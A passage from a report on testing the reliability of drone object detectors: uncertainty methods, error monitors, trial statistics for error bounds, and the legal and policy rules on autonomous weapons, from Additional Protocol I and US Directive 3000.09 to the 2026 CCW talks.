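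Combining the models' answers is also difficult. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) ran the six detectors trained on MDS-A, the simulated aerial images with different weather effects, on 15 sets of images with mixed weather. A majority vote did worse than the best single detector on every set. The vote's F1 score was 0.28 on the first set, against 0.57 for the best detector, and 0.05 against 0.18 on the hardest.

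Their own method first applies rules, learned from the training data, that reject suspicious detections. It then keeps as many of the remaining detections as it can while limiting how many objects have conflicting labels. It beat the best single detector on all 15 sets, by an average of 13.6%. A drone would probably gain less, because the researchers used the true boxes to match detections of the same object, and a drone in flight doesn't have them. Running six detectors also takes about six times as much computation as running one.

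### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a stated rate, such as 90%. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, tested it on frames from aerial videos showing seven kinds of scene, including fires, floods and traffic collisions. The simplest version has four steps:

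1. Set aside labelled images that the network has not trained on. Pourkamali-Anaraki used 261.
2. For each image, subtract the score of the correct label from 1. A large result means that the network gave the correct label little support.
3. Sort the results and take the one at position (261 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 236th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, keep every label that scores at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

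An image that scores 0.55 for "fire", 0.30 for "traffic collision" and under 0.15 for everything else would get a set of two labels. One real frame in the study got both labels because the light at a collision made it resemble a fire. With a small network, the sets contained the correct label 91% of the time and averaged 1.75 labels. The experiment classified whole images rather than detecting individual objects.

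The stated rate depends on the assumption, called exchangeability, that the images set aside and the new images behave like random draws from the same pool. Pourkamali-Anaraki drew all of them from one collection, so the assumption held by design. The assumption fails when a drone flies from farmland into snow, and the sets don't show that the 90% rate no longer applies. The rate is also an average over all images. If one image in ten is taken at dusk, a system could reach 90% by being right on 95% of daytime images and only 45% of dusk images.

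With an object detector, engineers can use the same reasoning to limit misses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, looked for the highest confidence threshold that satisfies

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × average share of objects missed + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

where n is the number of labelled images. With 100 images, the average share missed must be at most 19.2%, which leaves a small margin for chance. On driving images, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night scenes restored the 20% limit, but at a cost of 43 to 117 false alarms per image. An operator could do little with such a screen, even though it meets the stated limit. The software also has to know which conditions it is in to pick the right threshold, and the team's attempts to recognise the weather from the camera alone did not isolate fog.

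### Estimating accuracy without labels

A team in the field rarely has time to label images, so a way to estimate accuracy from the detector's output alone would be useful. The simplest estimate is the average confidence. If the scores average 0.9, the detector should be right about 90% of the time. This assumes that the detector is still calibrated, which may not be true.

Zang and colleagues tested estimates of a detector's error rate on coastal radar data, not camera images. They trained each detector on one recording and tested it on 70 others made under different sea conditions. Estimates based on average confidence were off by 32 percentage points with two classes and 38 with five, mostly because the detectors' confidence stayed high when they were wrong.

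Another way to estimate a detector's error rate is to compare the mix of its outputs with the mix of classes in its training data. Suppose half of the training examples were targets, but the detector now reports a target in only a fifth of cases, with full confidence. For the two mixes to match, 30% of the outputs would have to change, so the estimated error rate is about 30%. Estimates from two versions of this method were off by only 2 to 10 percentage points.

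The method assumes that the mix of classes stays much the same, which is a poor assumption for most drone flights. If a detector trained on equal numbers of military trucks and other vehicles flew over the district where only 50 of 10,000 vehicles are military trucks, the method would estimate an error rate of about 50% even if the detector classified every vehicle correctly.

### Objects without a box

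Calibrated confidence scores apply only to the boxes a detector draws, and it draws none around a hiker it misses. *TRIM* (2026), a study of laser-based detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, so low scores cannot reveal it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports that ordinary detectors give no probability that an area is empty, so there is nothing to recalibrate. When its researchers used box scores instead, they could correct the error for areas of one size, but the correction failed for other sizes.

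*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) shows that checking only the objects a detector reports can fail to reveal an increase in misses. In its results on driving images, YOLO11m found 55% of the people in clear daytime scenes, and 75% of its person detections were correct. On night images from another collection, it found only 36% of the people, although 74% of its person detections were still correct.

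Lowering the threshold cannot recover an object that has no box at all, as the darkest search-and-rescue images showed.

Another approach is to train a second network to predict misses from the detector's internal feature maps. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, ran detectors on labelled driving images, marked each image in which the detector had missed at least one object, and trained a small network to recognise those images. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.91, and it overlooked 3% to 21% of the images with a miss. The 3% alone does not show that the network works well, because a monitor that flagged every image would overlook none. In that test the AUROC was only 0.72, and the reported F1 implies that about 31% of the alarms were false.

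This kind of alarm is more useful in scenes with few objects than in crowded ones. In scenes as crowded as VisDrone's, small detectors miss something in nearly every image, so nearly every image would trigger a warning. Over empty hills, a warning that the detector may have missed someone would be valuable, but training the monitor would require many images of people the detector had missed in similar terrain.

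### Checking the whole image

Some failures are easier to predict from the conditions than from the detector's output. For most of their simulated conditions, Vinaykumar and Kamasani used a simple measurement to rank how severe the condition was in each image: average brightness for darkness, the share of saturated pixels for glare, edge strength for blur and contrast for haze. A drone could calculate all of these in flight. Rain had no usable measurement, because its streaks add edges to the image while the accompanying blur removes them.

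A contrast check alone would be a weak predictor of errors, as the comparison of smoke and dust showed. Light level is a better one, because every detector in the study failed when it was dark enough. The minimum light level has to be set for each detector, since Faster R-CNN worked on dimmer images than RT-DETR did. The drone should also measure the light directly or read the camera's exposure settings, because automatic exposure can make a dim scene look bright.

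Such a check can show that the drone has left its operational design domain (the conditions for which its developers have evidence of safe performance), but it cannot identify individual errors.

### Acting on a warning

The simplest response is abstention, or withholding a doubtful result, but its benefit can be uneven. Ngu and colleagues found that error-detection rules on MDS-A more than tripled precision on the hardest set for the detector trained in clear conditions. For the other five detectors, the rules raised precision by at most three points and sometimes lowered recall by up to five points. A possible miss leaves no result to withhold, so the equivalent is to record the area as "not searched" instead of "nobody found".

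The drone can also look again from lower down or from another angle, or switch to a thermal camera at dusk. Both take time and battery power, and a thermal camera also misses some objects. The drone can instead hand the decision to a person, who may be able to judge a doubtful object in a sharp picture but can do little with a black image. Keser and Knoll also mention a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which for a rescue drone might mean hovering or flying home.

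Warnings soon become less useful if they are too frequent. Suppose a drone checks one image a second for an hour, and the detector fails seriously in 1% of the 3,600 images. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other images gives about 32 correct warnings and 178 false ones, or one warning every 17 seconds. Investigating them all would leave an operator no time for anything else, but an operator who learns to dismiss them will probably dismiss the correct ones too. Warning only when the monitor detects the same problem in several separate images would reduce the number of warnings, but it would also delay them and miss brief failures.

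Handing over also requires a working radio link. Without one, the drone has to follow a rule that someone chose before take-off. A rescue drone can store the doubtful images, mark the area as unsearched and continue, which slows the team down. An armed drone that holds back whenever there is doubt protects people whom the software may have misidentified. But if warnings are common, an opponent could prevent many attacks by jamming the link. Commanders would then have a reason to let the drone attack at higher levels of doubt, which would weaken that protection.

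## How much testing is enough, and what do the rules require?

A team needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a detector errs less than once in 1,000 decisions. Neither the law of war nor US policy sets such a number. Both call for armed forces to examine new weapons before using them, but leave each force to decide how many errors are acceptable.

### The arithmetic of a perfect score

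Suppose a detector wrongly labels a share p of civilian vehicles as military trucks. The chance that it makes no mistake on n independent vehicles is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 vehicles without an error, the true error rate could still be 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. If the detector makes mistakes, the team needs more trials to show that the error rate is below the same limit.

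| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 10,500 |

The team has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps testing after an error until the results look good, it gives a bad detector extra chances to pass. A good detector can also fail. One that errs once in 2,000 vehicles, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error.

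Even one error in 1,000 may be too many when targets are rare. In the earlier district, with 50 military trucks among 10,000 vehicles, that error rate would produce about 10 false reports alongside 45 true ones. For 99% of the reports to be correct, the detector could mislabel no more than one civilian vehicle in 22,000. Showing that it meets this limit would take a test on about 66,000 civilian vehicles without an error.

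Measuring recall requires separate trials on real military trucks, which are usually scarce. Finding all 30 trucks in a trial shows only that a detector's recall is above about 90%.

### When 3,000 trials are really ten

The formula assumes that each trial is independent, but video frames seldom are. A rough correction is

independent trials ≈ n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of frames of each vehicle and r is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same vehicle. Suppose a test has 3,000 frames showing ten vehicles for ten seconds each. If the detector is either right about a vehicle in every frame or wrong in every frame, r is 1 and the test amounts to ten trials. A perfect score would then leave room for an error rate of 26%. Even if r is only 0.1, the 3,000 frames are worth about 97 trials, and the bound is 3%.

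Vehicles filmed at one site share the same light and background, so the number of sites may matter more than the number of vehicles. All the aerial views in the STORE footage, for example, came from one site.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the system made no errors in 2,700 trials by day and 300 at dusk, the bound is 0.1% for the whole test but 1% for dusk alone. Test reports should therefore give the number of trials and errors for each condition.

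Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes expensive. Four light levels, three kinds of weather, three heights and three types of terrain make 108 combinations, and 3,000 trials of each would come to 324,000. A team can reduce the number by accepting looser bounds where errors do little harm, or by forbidding flights in conditions it hasn't tested.

Random trials, however many, cannot show how well a detector will work against an opponent who adapts. Suppose one tarpaulin pattern in 10,000 makes the detector miss a truck. A random sample of 3,000 tarpaulins would contain no such pattern about three times in four. But an opponent who discovers the pattern can put it on every truck, raising the detector's miss rate from almost nothing to almost 100%. A useful test of deception therefore has people try to fool the system. The testers should report what those people knew about the detector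 and how long they needed, because the error rate means little without those details.

### What a sound test includes

Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, a common way to plan tests. It combines documented evidence with a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers work back from each hazard to a requirement for each component. For a rescue drone, one hazard is that the team marks a valley as searched while the hiker is still in it. The detector might then be required to find 90% of motionless people in dull clothing from 60 m, down to a stated light level. A benchmark score doesn't show whether a detector meets that requirement.

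The test images should come from sites that were not used in training. Holding back random frames isn't enough, because neighbouring frames show the same people and bushes. The team should also set the confidence threshold using other images and not change it afterwards.

The test flights can also measure the latency of the whole chain. They should last long enough for the chip to get as hot as it would in use, and the team should report the latency of the slowest frames as well as the average.

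Trials should increase darkness, fog, smoke and blur in small steps, because a detector can lose most of its accuracy between two widely spaced levels. At least some images should be taken in actual bad weather, since simulated fog is a poor guide to which model will do best in real fog. The trials should also include decoys, nets and patches, some of them made by people who know the detector.

If an operator will check the detections, the team has to test the operator and the software together, and compare the result with each working alone. Operators should receive as many detections as on a real shift, most of them false if the target is rare. Some scenes should contain people or vehicles that the software has missed. Ten operators who make 300 decisions each do not provide 3,000 independent trials, because decisions by the same operator are correlated, as are frames of the same truck.

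Testing also continues after deployment. Hodge and colleagues want the system to log every violation of its requirements, because violations may invalidate the safety case. The system can't log a target it doesn't detect, so someone would have to look for misses in a random sample of the images in which the detector found nothing.

### Testing again after each change

A test result applies only to the version tested. Retraining, quantization, a new camera or a different threshold can change the errors.

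Engineers usually check a changed program with a regression test, which repeats old tests to find anything that has got worse. For a retrained detector, this means running it on stored images from earlier conditions and on new images of the conditions that prompted the retraining. Testers need to compare the old and new versions object by object, because versions with equal scores can miss different people.

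Frequent retraining also gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose a team tries 20 versions, each with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 3,000 fresh trials, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team reuses the same images, engineers learn which ones cause errors and may fix those without fixing similar cases. A team that retrains every month therefore needs a steady supply of labelled images that it uses only for testing.

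### Duties under the law of war

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of distinction limits attacks to fighters and military objects, and requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure whether that person is one. Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

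Whether a detection is good enough for this purpose depends on how reliable the detector is in that place and light. In the district with 50 military trucks, a single report was correct 18% of the time. A commander would have little basis for relying on a report without knowing that figure, and could hardly treat one report as verification after learning it. What is feasible also varies. If the drone has time to circle the vehicle or descend for a sharper picture, the duty may require that.

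Article 36 requires each state party to the protocol to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. That wording is a strong reason to report test results separately for each condition. A reviewer might find a detector acceptable over open desert by day but not in a town at dusk, and an overall average would not support either finding. The article doesn't require particular tests, set an acceptable error rate or oblige states to publish their reviews. It also doesn't settle whether a retrained detector counts as a new weapon.

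The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it must still follow the rules on distinction and precautions under customary law, and its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

### What US and Ukrainian rules require

The main US rule on testing autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Changes to the system require further testing to check that its safety features still work. The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum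 number of trials.

Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this if there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of these decisions and a working group to oversee them, but no major new limits.

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. CSIS reports that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered yearly reviews of the directive and an update within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

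A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, subject to safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed legislation that would define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive leaves vague. The legislation would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Investigators could use these records to work out error rates in combat, which they can't do from wreckage like that left by the Zaporizhzhia strike.

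Ukraine's written rules are stricter but less developed. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article on the Ukrainian news site UNITED24 Media, reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages. But the country has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. The article also repeats drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of ten drones that flew without human control near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Operators later sent other drones to look and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. This is one person's account, and the current rules may be newer than the flight. Even so, the ban is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's statement that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently.

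### Should tests cover the red cross?

The law of war protects medical staff, vehicles and buildings that display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. Yet the US military has no specific requirement that targeting software recognise these emblems, according to *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a 2026 Just Security article. The article proposes a pass/fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that the software had passed tests covering local aid organisations and civilian conditions.

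The article argues that failing to test for emblems falls short of the duty to take feasible precautions. Its legal argument is stronger than its evidence about current software. It says that emblems "appear" to be absent from military training data, but outsiders cannot check this. It also suggests that software may have contributed to strikes on civilian cars that had been loaded with water jugs, in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023. It concedes, however, that it is impossible to know how the attackers chose those targets.

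One objection is that an enemy could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. Just Security replies that such misuse is already illegal and does not release the attacker from the duty to protect civilians. The proposed test covers only what the software recommends, so an operator could still examine a suspicious truck and use their own judgement. A drone without an operator would have to leave the truck alone, so an attacker using such drones would lose more military advantage under the rule.

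The camera may also fail to show the emblem. From 100 m, a cross one metre wide spans about 37 pixels in the full photograph from the earlier example, but only about four after the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide. At night, red and white paint at the same temperature may look alike to a thermal camera. These problems limit the assurance a test can give, but they are also a reason to run one, because the results would show the distance and light at which the software stops recognising emblems.

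Many aid workers don't use a protected emblem. The article cites the World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in Gaza in April 2024. The convoy was visibly marked, but an aid group's own logo is not one of the three emblems, so software could pass the proposed test and still fail to recognise such a convoy. Aid convoys can also look military, with armoured vehicles travelling in formation. The article recommends that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set up a working group to agree on training data and standards for recognising aid workers as well as emblems.

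A pass/fail test needs a second test alongside it, because software that never recommended a strike would pass the first. Testers would also have to measure how often the software mistakes awnings, advertisements or flags for an emblem. Most civilians carry no emblem, so the absence of one must never count as evidence that someone is a lawful target. The article calls emblem recognition a first step that would not eliminate civilian harm.

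### The UN talks

International negotiations have not produced a testing standard. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. They failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty at a conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide later whether to make it binding.

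On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST says that total includes states that are only open to negotiations.

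Under the consensus rule, a few objections were enough to weaken the text. Løvold (2026) describes the last night of drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article published by Lex International, which favours a treaty. At about 2:00 a.m., the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

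Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, it argued that talks on these weapons must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says Washington largely wants individual states to set their own controls in line with humanitarian law. The argument for this view is that the rules on distinction and precautions apply to every attack, whatever the technology.

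Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The general duties fall on people who judge a particular attack, but a drone that searches for its own target makes the final selection after the last human decision. Existing law also leaves each state to review its own weapons, often in secret, with no common standard for evidence.

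The ICRC (2026) had called on states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. It considers the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and said after the conference that it regretted the outcome. The ICRC and the UN want to ban autonomous weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, as well as those that deliberately target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

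Under the first of these two bans, a state would need evidence of how its weapon behaves in each setting, so test results would help decide whether the weapon was legal. Treaty drafters would still have to say how much evidence is enough. The second ban would apply however well the weapon performed, so a drone that attacks anything labelled "person" would be illegal even if 3,000 trials had shown no error.

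After the outcome in Geneva, any member of the CCW can still veto either ban. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from such weapons will have to pursue rules elsewhere. A treaty outside the CCW could avoid the veto, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States have shown little sign of joining.
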